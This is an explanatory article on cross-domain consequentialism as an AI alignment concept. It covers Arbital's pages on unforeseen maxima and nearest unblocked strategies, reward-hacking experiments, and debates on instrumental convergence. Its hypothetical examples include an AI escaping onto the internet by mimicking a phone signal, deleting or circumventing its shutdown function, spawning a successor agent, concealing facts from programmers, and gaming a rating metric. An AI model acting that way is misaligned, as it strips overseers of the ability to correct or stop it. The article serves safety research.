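# Cross-domain consequentialism as an advanced-agent property

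## What cross-domain consequentialism means

Cross-domain consequentialism is the ability to choose actions by their predicted results when the causes linking action to result span several fields of knowledge. A person who enters a chess tournament to earn grocery money has this ability, which a chess program lacks. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is used in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. Yudkowsky counts it among the "advanced agent properties", abilities that are likely to create new safety problems when an AI system gains them. "Consequentialism" here means a way of thinking. It is also the name of the ethical theory that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, but the argument about AI does not require that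 theory to be true.

### The Arbital pages

Yudkowsky set out the idea on Arbital, a website he started in early 2015 with a programmer who wrote all the code. They hoped to build a better Wikipedia, with each page explaining a single concept. They most wanted to explain AI safety. *Arbital postmortem*, the programmer's history of the project, dates a private version for MIRI to the end of 2015. In 2016 the team turned to mathematics because they thought a site about AI safety alone would not win general acceptance. At its peak Arbital had about a dozen regular writers, and the original project ended in 2017.

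The alignment pages date from about 2015 to 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* (2025), a selection by the team that runs the forum LessWrong. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano wrote some of them, but Yudkowsky wrote far more. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) estimates his contribution at about a quarter of a million words. In that post, the team announced that it had moved the public pages to LessWrong with MIRI's help. A mirror on GreaterWrong, another interface to the forum, also keeps them online.

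Cross-domain consequentialism seems never to have had its own page on Arbital. The phrase is a link in Arbital's raw text, but no such page appears among the finished ones on advanced agent properties. The phrase also appears in a to-do list at the bottom of the page that introduces those properties. Arbital's writers often linked to pages that did not exist yet, to mark concepts that still needed explaining. Readers have to piece the definition together from a paragraph in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* and some short passages in its *Advanced agent properties*.

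### Choosing by forecast

Consequentialist reasoning means choosing an action because one predicts it will lead to a preferred outcome. Yudkowsky gives the example of a traveller who has no particular liking for airports but goes to one in order to be in Oxford the next day. He intends the idea to sound too obvious to need a name.

A consequentialist reasoner must be able to forecast what the available actions would lead to, rank the possible outcomes, search for actions whose forecast outcomes rank high, and output the action that ranks best. Arbital applies this to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI often used as an example, whose only goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. People often argue that such a machine would improve its own intelligence if it could. They are assuming that it can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, that the first forecast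 contains more paperclips, that it ranks futures by their number of paperclips, and that it outputs whichever action it predicts will lead to more of them. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a machine that had the goal but couldn't forecast the effects of self-improvement would have no basis for choosing it.

A reasoner can carry out the search by backward chaining. It starts from the outcome it wants and works out what event would cause it, then what would cause that event, and so on until it reaches something it can do now. A chess program usually searches forward instead, trying moves and looking ahead to where they lead. Both methods count as consequentialist reasoning because they choose actions based on their predicted results.

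Yudkowsky also gives a half-formal version. Let X be an action or a policy (a plan or rule of action) and let Y be the outcome. The system models P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, and selects the X that makes Y most likely:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x P(Y \mid X = x)$$

When Y is a quantity, such as the number of paperclips, a consequentialist selects an X that leads to a large Y. Any internal process that searches hard over a wide range of X counts as consequentialist, even if it isn't the part of the AI that issues its final actions.

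When forecasts are uncertain, ranking the outcomes is not always enough to choose an action. Suppose an agent ranks outcome A above B and B above C. The ranking does not settle whether it should take B for certain or accept a coin toss between A and C. To choose consistently, it needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. But an early revision of the page adds that expected utility maximization is only a special case, and that the argument about AI does not need it. An agent with a rough ranking and an inconsistent attitude to risk still chooses actions by their predicted results, so showing that an AI system has no coherent utility function does not show that it lacks the property.

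### From one domain to many

A domain is a field with its own options and rules, such as chess, network security or human psychology. A chess program that searches far ahead is fully consequentialist within its domain, because it selects moves based on the positions it predicts they will lead to. But its only options are legal chess moves, and it predicts nothing beyond the end of the game.

Yudkowsky's contrasting example begins on the same board. A player makes a move that wins a game, and the game wins a tournament with prize money. The player uses the money to rent a car and drives to a supermarket to buy milk. Playing strength helps only with the first step. For the rest, the player needs some knowledge of how tournaments pay out, what money can buy and where to find milk, and has to combine it all into one plan.

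In his general case, a system that wants Z reasons back to a W that causes X, which causes Y, which causes Z, although each belongs to a different domain and takes different knowledge to understand. His example is an AI that wants more computing power and thinks of accessing its own memory in a pattern that imitates a mobile phone signal, so that it can escape onto the internet. To find this plan, it would have to see the link between memory accesses and radio signals, and know that nearby phones connect to the internet, that the internet has computers it could use, and that people would try to stop it if they noticed. A specialist in any one of these subjects could miss the plan. Arbital therefore lists the ability as one that "probably requires generality", meaning the capacity to learn new domains instead of coming with a fixed set.

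A bee can make a hive and a beaver can make a dam, but neither can look at the other's work and see how to build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. When Yudkowsky wrote this, AI systems had the same limitation. Some could learn a variety of Atari games with very little setup, but none could relate what it had learned to, for example, computer security or the people running it.

The half-formal version and the milk example do not quite agree. In the half-formal version, "cross-domain" means that the range of X, the thing selected, covers many domains. But in the milk example, the first action is a chess move, which is a very narrow X, and only the forecast crosses domains. The two fit together if X is the whole plan, including the car rental, which is probably what Yudkowsky had in mind, since he speaks of selecting policies as well as actions. The difference still matters in practice.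 Limiting a system to text output severely restricts its first steps, but does not shorten the chains of events it can foresee its text causing.

### Results without forecasts

Yudkowsky uses the term "pseudoconsequentialism" for behaviour that past selection or reinforcement has fitted to an outcome without anything in the process predicting that outcome. For example, spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but no prediction went into the design. Spiders whose webs caught prey left more offspring, and over millions of years their genes became common.

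His other example is a program that learns the video game Pong by reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a system more likely to repeat whatever has earned it a reward. The program may have no model of what different paddle movements would lead to, and may only repeat the moves that won last time. As long as the game stays the same, an observer can still predict the program well by supposing that it moves in order to win.

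The difference shows when the environment changes, as in the standard example of birth control. Human sexual desire spread because it led our ancestors to have children, and contraception breaks that link. A designer who chose genes by forecasting their effects could have started on a new design as soon as contraception became available. Natural selection works only through births that have already happened or failed to happen, so human genes still suit the old environment and will for many generations. A rough test for any system is to break the link between an action and its usual result, then see whether the behaviour changes when the system learns of the break or only after the bad results have piled up.

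Yudkowsky worked through much of this years before Arbital, in a November 2007 blog post called *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*. The post traces how a nut that a male squirrel eats today leads to offspring months later, through digestion, stored fat, surviving the winter, mating and fertilization. He argues that only a human brain can imagine a causal chain that is so long and crosses so many domains. Natural selection can still exploit the chain because it works through actual outcomes, not imagined ones, but this takes "millions of years and billions of dead bodies". Evolution's usual shortcut was to produce brains that find calories rewarding, so that each animal learns which foods contain them.

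Natural selection crosses domains without forecasting, and the same post also describes an animal that forecasts within a single narrow domain. In a 1970 experiment, chimpanzees saw food in a locked transparent box, whose key was in a second transparent box, and so on through five boxes. Another series of five led to nothing. Offered the two starting keys, the chimpanzees learned to take the one that led to the food. Yudkowsky accepts this as real backward chaining, though it involves only keys and boxes. He knew of no species outside the primates that could do it, but a reader replied that whales, dolphins, the crow family and octopuses can.

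In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky named "consequentialism and cross-domain generality" as things that natural selection and intelligence have in common. The later Arbital pages keep the comparison but add the prefix "pseudo-" when describing natural selection's consequentialism.

### The 2008 definition of intelligence

The phrase "cross-domain" had its first prominent use in a definition. In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimization. He had explained the "optimization" part in *Measuring Optimization Power*, the post just before. Take all the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and count how many are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If k outcomes out of N are that good, the agent has hit a target of size k/N, and in bits its optimization power is

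$$\log_2 \frac{N}{k}$$

A reader called Toby tested this measure on a toy problem, which was to output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. A pleasant song in a sound file of the same length scores lower because far more strings would do, yet composing it is plainly harder. Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that the first problem looks easy only to someone who sees the pattern at once. For a searcher trying strings at random, it would be harder than the song. This defends the measure but leaves it some way from what people ordinarily mean by a clever solution.

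"Efficient" meant dividing by the resources used, so that evolution, which had billions of years to work, would not count as highly intelligent. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this division makes little sense, and that one should ask how output varies with each kind of input. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving", a way of reminding people to pay attention to resources. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) nevertheless adopted the definition as an imprecise working one. It is close to the definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

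Neither the count of outcomes nor the division by resources includes the number of domains, so Yudkowsky used examples to convey that part. They already included the bee and the beaver, in a passage that *How difficult is Artificial Intelligence?* (Keenan 2008) quoted at length. Another example was a tiger that follows a man who runs and waits below if he climbs a tree, but is defeated by poisoned meat because tigers can't learn about poison. Yudkowsky also wanted a definition that would give credit for taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand. He wrote that in real life this "is not illegal, it is creative", although no such move exists in a chess program's domain.

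### A threshold for problems

Arbital deliberately leaves the word "advanced" informal and doesn't try to measure it. An advanced agent property marks a point in AI development when we should expect some real-world ability to appear, along with some alignment problem. For example, Yudkowsky expects an AI to resist being switched off if it has cross-domain consequentialism and also knows that it is a computer with an off-switch, which he calls big-picture strategic awareness. Both are therefore advanced agent properties. It doesn't matter to him whether people call a program "truly intelligent" if it is building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star.

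These properties are also not meant as signals to start work on a problem. Developers may need to have solved the problem by the time the matching ability appears, in which case it would be too late to start after somebody observes the ability.

There is probably no sharp threshold for cross-domain consequentialism. Yudkowsky traces the worrying strategies to "some degree of consequentialism" and some degree of understanding of the relevant domains. A reader of the page complained that he shifts between two pictures, one in which the agents that matter are extremely powerful and another in which most of the difficulty comes earlier, while AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The second picture seems to fit cross-domain consequentialism better. A system might plan very well across programming and network security but hardly at all where its plans depend on how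 people will react. The problems to expect from it would then depend on which domains it can connect and how rich they are. A rich domain is one too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies.

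## Why a wider search finds unforeseen plans and gets around patches

A large domain is rich only if people also cannot set firm limits on what could happen in it. Pure chess fails this condition because, although nobody can search every line of play, anyone can be certain that no sequence of legal moves will drug the opponent. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky uses the term "logical chess" for an imagined universe that consists of the board and two players, with the rules of chess as its laws of physics.

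Real-world chess, played across a table, is a rich domain. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some ways to win without playing better chess. A player could annoy the opponent, offer them candy to lose, drug them, bribe the referee, switch the pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. These plans require knowledge of people, drugs or cameras rather than skill at chess, so finding them requires cross-domain consequentialism.

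*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) makes the same point from the observer's side. A beginner can't foresee what the strongest chess program will play, but knows that it won't knock over the board. A system can surprise people even if it is less competent than they are overall, because it may search a part of a rich domain that they handle badly, or know facts that they lack. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but would see no merit in a sketch of an air conditioner.

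### The unforeseen maximum

A designer who gives an AI a goal usually has some way of meeting it in mind. Let U be the goal, V the designer's own standard of a good result, and $\Pi_N$ the set of policies that the designer thinks of. Among these, $\pi_1$ scores highest on U. It is also good by V, so the designer expects an AI that maximizes U to do something good. But the AI searches a larger set, $\Pi_M$, which contains $\pi_1$ and may also contain a policy $\pi_0$ with

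$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] < \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$ is the score on U that one should expect from following $\pi$. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* takes its title from this situation. Adding options to a search can raise the best available score on U or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. There is no such guarantee for V.

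The page's main example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing what it senses, meaning that it should keep finding patterns that let it store its observations in less space. He thought this would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that it would instead build a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The stream looks like noise and hardly compresses until the AI gets the key, which lets it compress the stream to almost nothing. The device can then start again with a new key. In the symbols above, art and science are $\pi_1$ and the device is $\pi_0$.

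Schmidhuber may have missed this plan because people trying to meet a goal look for plans they would like. That explains why designers overlook bad plans, but not why the highest-scoring plan would be bad. To explain this, Arbital's *Edge instantiation* relies on computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. An AI that maximizes the number of smiles would make each one as small as possible and end up with molecular smiley faces.

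A modest target may not avoid this. Suppose an agent only has to get four buckets of water into a cauldron, and extra water earns it nothing. It can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

The argument assumes that V is complex. If people could write down everything they value, they could make that the AI's goal, and its best plan would also be theirs. The argument also assumes that a capable agent doesn't automatically pursue what its designers meant. If both assumptions hold, testing offers limited reassurance, because a weaker version of the AI may search a smaller set of plans that does not include $\pi_0$.

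### Penalties and the next-best plan

Once the designer knows about $\pi_0$, the natural response is to add a patch, meaning a penalty or prohibition that excludes that kind of behaviour. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that the AI will then often choose the most similar plan that the patch does not cover.

In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine, then to researching a drug that nobody has listed. They ban any machine or human from forcing drugs on people, so it plans an advertising campaign to make people want heroin. They penalize that too, and it goes back to helping with the garbage. By the time it thinks of altering human brains to produce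 their own opiates, it is too capable for the programmers to edit it against its will.

Each round has the same form. The AI's goal $U_i$ has its best attainable score at a plan $X_i$ that people dislike. They write a penalty $P_i$ to exclude it, which gives a new goal:

$$U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$$

The best plan under $U_{i+1}$ looks acceptable until the AI's set of options grows. The best plan then becomes $X_{i+1}$, which resembles $X_i$ but lies just outside $P_i$. The AI behaves well between rounds, so the programmers have some reason to believe they have fixed it.

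Arbital predicts this under three conditions. The AI must choose by consequences, or run some other search in which whatever favoured the blocked plan also favours similar ones. The domain must be rich. And the AI's goal must leave out some of what people value there. Tic-tac-toe is too simple to meet the second condition, since a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square does the same job. The third condition fails in chess because the rules define winning completely, so nobody has to keep patching the definition. Paul Christiano commented that a goal with ad hoc penalties looked too hopeless for anyone to build, but he accepted the basic reasoning.

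In an invented example, a company tells an AI to get the highest possible customer rating. Its managers expect it to answer calls faster, which would bring the rating to 70. The AI also finds four plans that the managers don't want, and they patch the problem by banning each one as it comes up.

| Plans banned so far | Best remaining plan | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | Edit the ratings database | 99 |
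| Editing | Pay customers for ratings | 95 |
| Editing, paying | Give vouchers for ratings | 94 |
| Editing, paying, vouchers | Poll only happy customers | 88 |
| All four | Answer calls faster | 70 |
| All four, after a new option appears | Have a partner firm pay customers | 93 |

The honest plan, answering calls faster, scores 70 and ranks first only after four patches. It loses first place when the AI learns that a partner firm could make the payments, which no ban covers. Penalties could replace the bans only if they were large enough. A 20-point penalty for editing the database would leave that plan at 79, still ahead of the honest plan.

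The next-best plan need not be the most similar one. Paying customers for ratings is not much like editing a database, and it comes next only because it has the next-highest score. Predicting that the AI will move to a *similar* plan requires assuming that similar plans work for similar reasons and so score about the same. This holds for payments and vouchers, since both give customers something in return for a rating. Arbital gives the similar example of an imaginary early chess program that keeps throwing its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmer forbids that, it may throw the queen to the left edge for the same strange reason. Where the assumption fails, people who check only plans similar to the last one will miss the next bad plan.

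### How many bad plans the bans must catch

The managers could try to ban all the bad plans in advance. Suppose that 100 harmful plans would beat the honest one, and that the bans catch each of them with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that they catch all 100 is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Missing a single plan is enough to cause trouble, because the search picks the best plan that remains. To catch all 100 with probability 0.99, the managers would have to miss no more than about one plan in 10,000.

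The chance of catching all 100 plans depends heavily on the assumption that the managers catch each one independently. If one rule covers every plan, and the managers have a 99% chance of getting that rule right, they have a 99% chance of catching everything. If instead exactly one plan always slips through, and each is equally likely to be that one, they never catch everything, even though they still have a 99% chance of catching any given plan. In the ratings example, a ban on offering anything in return for a rating would cover the money, the vouchers and the partner firm, but not the database. The 99% figure is itself suspect, because the managers would probably estimate it from plans they had thought of, and the AI's search also finds others.

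Yudkowsky has a reason to expect the misses to be largely independent. Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines its title term as the tendency of a problem to return in another form after each simple fix, and traces it to two sources. One is instrumental convergence, as when each attempt to patch in a working off-switch leaves the AI another way to keep running. The other is the complexity of human values. Mathematical skill seems to have a common core, so a system that could prove Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture by itself could probably also work out Gödel's theorem. But human values, according to this argument, are many separate things, and getting one of them right does not ensure that the system gets the others right.

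The single word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules with no simple boundary, so an AI that has learned not to put botulinum toxin in a burrito may not have learned to avoid ricin. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty and so would repeat the same "best" day forever.

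Experiments on reward hacking in language models give some support to both sides. In reward hacking, a system in training raises its score without doing the task better. It can do this by repeating whatever earned reward, without forecasting, so these experiments test whether patches work against search in general and provide little evidence about planning across domains.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a fixed penalty for each hack detected in training also reduced hacking on tests outside the training task. Raising the penalty lowered the hacking rate from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of programming problems and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. This suggests that not every hack needs its own patch, although the penalty left substantial hacking on the first set.

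The closest match to Arbital's loop is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026). They trained a language model to write a counsellor's replies to patients, and scored each reply with a reward model that predicts the preferences of clinical psychologists. Every five training steps, a second language model checked 32 sampled replies for bad habits that seemed to raise the reward model's scores, and could add one penalty to a list. Each penalty that applied to a reply took half a point off its score.

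With the patches, quality on a separate test scored from 1 to 6 averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 without them. Without the patches, quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. But even with the patches, the proposer kept finding more to penalize. Five of the 20 penalties it wrote target replies padded with explanations the patient hadn't asked for, and it added these at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. This looks like the nearest unblocked strategy, though the proposer may partly have been describing one persistent behavior in new words, despite a check meant to prevent duplicates.

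Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the cause by retraining the reward model on about 15,000 new comparisons that marked down the known habits, then starting again. The retraining may well have removed many of the old faults, but test quality rose and then fell as before, and most of the habits the proposer now found were new.

How well a fix works also depends on where it acts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared ways to stop small models from cheating on programming tasks. Penalties from a judge model worked less well than changing how strongly training reinforced each suspect answer. The paper attributes this to the trained model's freedom to "route around the blocked direction".

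### Learning the rule behind the patches

A child scolded for breaking a white vase understands that they shouldn't break blue ones either. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that an AI might learn from patches in the same way. In his example, a cleaning robot gets separate patches against breaking white, blue and red vases. It could infer from what the patches have in common that it should not break vases of any color. Even the first patch requires some generalization, since the robot has to recognize a white vase in any light. Armstrong hoped that enough examples might let an AI infer quite different prohibitions, such as one on imprisoning small children. He left open whether it would instead learn to manipulate the people who issue the patches.

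Such an AI would have to identify the rule people had in mind, but examples usually fit several rules. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine language models could do this in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed each model up to 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a moral value was always paired with a surface feature. For instance, the user might always prefer a formally worded option that avoided harm to an informal one that was fair. Then they swapped the two styles and asked which option the user would choose.

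The models followed the value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Instructions to follow the value raised the figure somewhat, but it stayed below 50%. The examples fitted both readings, so the models made no logical error, and they were predicting someone else's choices, not deciding how to act. But a list of patches is ambiguous in the same way, and the result suggests that language models do not reliably resolve the ambiguity as people would want.

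They do much better when asked whether an outcome is good. Matthew Barnett built an argument on this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and would give its answer when asked. Programmers might therefore not need to write out human values, because a program could ask a language model about each outcome. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had treated *specifying* good outcomes as a hard problem in its own right, and that it was turning out easier than they had said. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

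Yudkowsky replies that understanding a value is different from pursuing it. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary machine that resets time until its user's wish comes true. For every wish, the machine treats a press of its regret button as a terrible outcome. So when a wish goes wrong, a burning beam falls on the user before they can reach the button. In a May 2024 note, he wrote that the essay is about how much has to go into what an AI wants, and was never about what an AI could understand.

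People who share his view add that experience will correct an AI's false beliefs but not its unwanted preferences. An AI that is wrong about chemistry will make bad predictions, but one that doesn't care about people can still predict them well. Critics answer that training can correct conduct as well as beliefs, in as much detail as the trainers like. That seems right for cases that the trainers see and can judge, but plans that nobody foresaw are harder to correct.

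Barnett's proposal also has a problem that does not depend on what the AI cares about. If a program rewards an AI for plans that a language model approves, the model's approval becomes the new U, and the AI may find plans that the model wrongly approves. The reward model in the counselling experiment played a similar but narrower role, and training exposed its weaknesses twice.

*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* takes a position between the two. It agrees that an AI won't follow our wishes merely because it understands them, but argues that people could use its understanding to set its goals. Early writers on alignment ruled this out because they expected an AI to improve so fast that people would have to set its goals before it learned anything. Deep networks below human level do not seem to learn in such sudden jumps, so there may be time to stop partway and use what the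 network already knows.

### Approved categories of action

Arbital proposes letting the AI use only kinds of plans that people have approved, instead of subtracting bad plans from an ever-growing set. It is hard to say what counts as the same kind. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 are examples of a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and numbers of any size. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and admits far less. A conservative learner prefers a fairly simple rule that admits as few new cases as possible. If it has seen five good burritos, it should be able to make a sixth that differs a little from all of them, and people would not have to list the poisons to leave out, because none of the five contained any.

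The same preference can apply to the steps of a plan. A conservative planner makes a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, even if it could assemble one with molecular machines. When an unusual step seems much better, the planner can flag it and ask the user. A powerful enough search might still find a dangerous plan that technically falls within an approved category, so the category's boundary must have no loopholes.

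The restriction also makes the AI less useful, because it excludes good surprises along with bad ones. Suppose the AI in the ratings example thinks of repairing the product fault behind most of the calls. The repair would bring the rating to 85, and the managers would welcome it. If they have approved only faster answering and similar plans, the rating stays at 70 until someone reviews the repair. Reviews take time, and they work only when the reviewer can see why a plan is good, which someone from the eleventh century could not have done for the air conditioner.

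## The link to instrumental convergence, and attempts to remove consequentialism

A patch is especially hard to get right when the plan it forbids would help with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would do best to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* introduces the idea with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds huge metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The traveller can't tell what the machine is for, but can guess that somebody built it for a purpose, because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with almost anything one might want to make.

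### The same steps for different goals

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies, and let $X$ be some simply described part of it, such as all the policies that involve gathering more resources. An agent with the goal $U_k$ selects the best policy it can find, $\pi_k$. Yudkowsky calls $X$ convergent if, for most goals,

$$\pi_k \in X, \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi]$$

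"Most goals" means little without a way of counting goals. Yudkowsky suggests writing them as computer programs, between 20 and 1,000 bits long, that score outcomes. He drops any that would take too long to run or would leave an agent no practical way to search for good policies. $X$ is convergent if, for at least 90% of the remaining goals, the best policy an agent can find is in $X$. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and he judges by intuition whether a given $X$ would meet it.

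An agent needs no separate drive for any of these steps. People on a plane bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there, not because they all enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer can gather energy without liking energy, so a designer can't prevent this by leaving out a drive to gather it. Separate drives are possible, though. Humans are curious about facts whether or not they are useful, which Yudkowsky traces to our ancestors having learned by reinforcement for a long time before they could plan.

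Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents do by default. An AI with the goal of making paperclips without superconductors will not build superconductors, and one with a small task and a penalty for large side effects might gather only what the task requires. Yudkowsky claims that people would have to design such exceptions on purpose, but he isn't predicting what any laboratory will build. An agent also follows a convergent strategy only when doing so serves its goal. A chess program usually protects its pawns, but it gives one up when that is the best way to reach checkmate.

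A convergent strategy must also be the best option, not just a useful one. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is more useful for getting there than staying at home, but it is a poor choice if someone else sells one for $400. "Gather resources" passes this test more easily than "mine resources with pickaxes", because it is hard to think of a better plan that involves gathering none. Yudkowsky applies the same test to hopeful arguments. Trading with people and respecting their property might produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but these strategies aren't convergent if an AI could make far more by ignoring property.

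### From the chess engine to the off-switch

The strategies Yudkowsky lists come largely from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, gaining computing power and improving one's own thinking. A chess engine does none of these, although it is thoroughly consequentialist. No position on its board represents someone switching it off, so its search can't score that as a loss.

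Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* describes the knowledge that the engine lacks. The system would have to know that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers have beliefs and goals, and that the wider world affects whether it gets what it wants. This knowledge is not enough, because a program could correctly answer a question about what happens when somebody switches it off without using the answer to choose what to do.

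To act on the knowledge that it can be switched off, a paperclip-making AI must predict that a suspicious programmer might press the switch, which would stop the computer and leave fewer paperclips. It must then look for an action that prevents one of these steps. The steps involve psychology, computing and manufacturing, so this takes cross-domain consequentialism. Arbital's threshold for worrying about an off-switch therefore requires both that ability and awareness of the switch.

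Even a rough understanding of its situation may give an AI a reason to resist its programmers. It might grasp that they can change its goals before it understands phones or network security, so it could have a reason to resist before it has any good way to do so. If it can also model what the programmers believe, it has a reason to keep them from learning anything that would make them shut it down. Yudkowsky wants workable solutions in place before this awareness emerges, because the first line of defence is that the AI isn't looking for ways around its safeguards.

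Arbital's page on patch resistance illustrates both instrumental convergence and failed patches with a story about a shutdown button. Programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more by staying on. When they add a huge penalty for deleting or blocking the function, the AI lets the shutdown happen but writes another function that restarts it afterwards. When they penalize running after a shutdown, it builds a separate agent to pursue its goal while it is off.

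Larger penalties would not help, because the AI never incurs one. Each patch blocks one way for the AI to keep running but leaves its reason for doing so. In the customer-ratings example, a better goal would have fixed the problem. Here, if the convergence claim is right, most replacement goals would give the AI the same reason to keep running.

### Desires drawn at random

Bostrom argues from instrumental convergence that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests that argument on Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. He separates the claim that power would be useful to Sia from the claim that it would be rational for her to pursue it. Only the second claim bears on how she will behave. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to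 try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same distinction by pointing out that people do not necessarily rob banks even if they could get away with it. This is a harder case for the convergence argument than the billionaire's, because people may hold back for reasons other than effort or risk.

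Gallow models Sia's desires as a number $D(W)$ for each way $W$ that the world could go, including what Sia does. He draws these numbers independently, from distributions that are symmetric around a common average. So, given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings her vast resources and the other nothing.

With three or more options, some choices become likelier than others. Sia's expected utility for an act is an average of $D$ over the act's possible results, weighted by the probability $P_A(W)$ of each. If all the numbers come from one normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the standard deviation of that average is

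$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

This equals $\sigma$ for an act whose result is certain and about $0.71\sigma$ for a coin toss between two results. An act with a wider spread more often comes out best, and also more often worst. So Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The bias can be modest. In an illustration with three acts, Gallow gives them chances of 38%, 33% and 29% of coming out best.

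He finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. One is towards keeping options open. Suppose she can take the first of ten prizes now, or wait and take any of the other nine later. If her desires for the prizes are all drawn from the same distribution, the first prize is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

The other is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and changing her desires would make her choose *a*. If she keeps them, she can have whichever she now prefers. She is comparing one random number with the higher of two others, so in this simple case she keeps her desires two times in three.

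Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, new technology or self-improvement. Keeping options open can work against survival. Suppose a Sia with random desires can either make a safe choice that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. It will probably play the first round.

He concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction only weakly, because they make some acts more likely than others without making any of them likely. A person asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. It is also unclear whether the biases favour harming people. An attempt to exterminate humanity might leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded, and a world with no other agents might give Sia fewer choices to make.

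A defender of instrumental convergence can object to how Gallow draws Sia's desires. He draws the value she places on each future independently at random, an assumption he grants only for the sake of argument. So you can't infer from how much she values a future with a thousand paperclips how much she values the same future with one more. Hardly any desires drawn this way would fit into one of Yudkowsky's short programs, which have to score a vast number of futures by some pattern, such as a count. Extra resources help with many such patterns. Even an agent that wanted as few paperclips as possible could use extra resources to find and destroy the existing ones. Gallow's theorems therefore apply to a distribution that real goals probably don't follow, while Yudkowsky has no theorem for his more plausible distribution.

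According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that the best policies for random rewards tend to move towards high-power states in a wide class of environments. But Gallow notes that they define power as having more options. Their result therefore fits the bias he describes towards keeping options open, and he denies that this amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense.

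Instead of using the random draw, *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues from premises about an agent's persistence that people's ability to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. It concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive is not enough to make a prediction without also knowing its size.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in the convergence claim but doubts how much it predicts, because without knowing an agent's goals, it isn't always clear which option gives it more power. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, so this helps its defender in the most dangerous cases but much less with systems that have no such chance.

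### Oracles, imitators and approval

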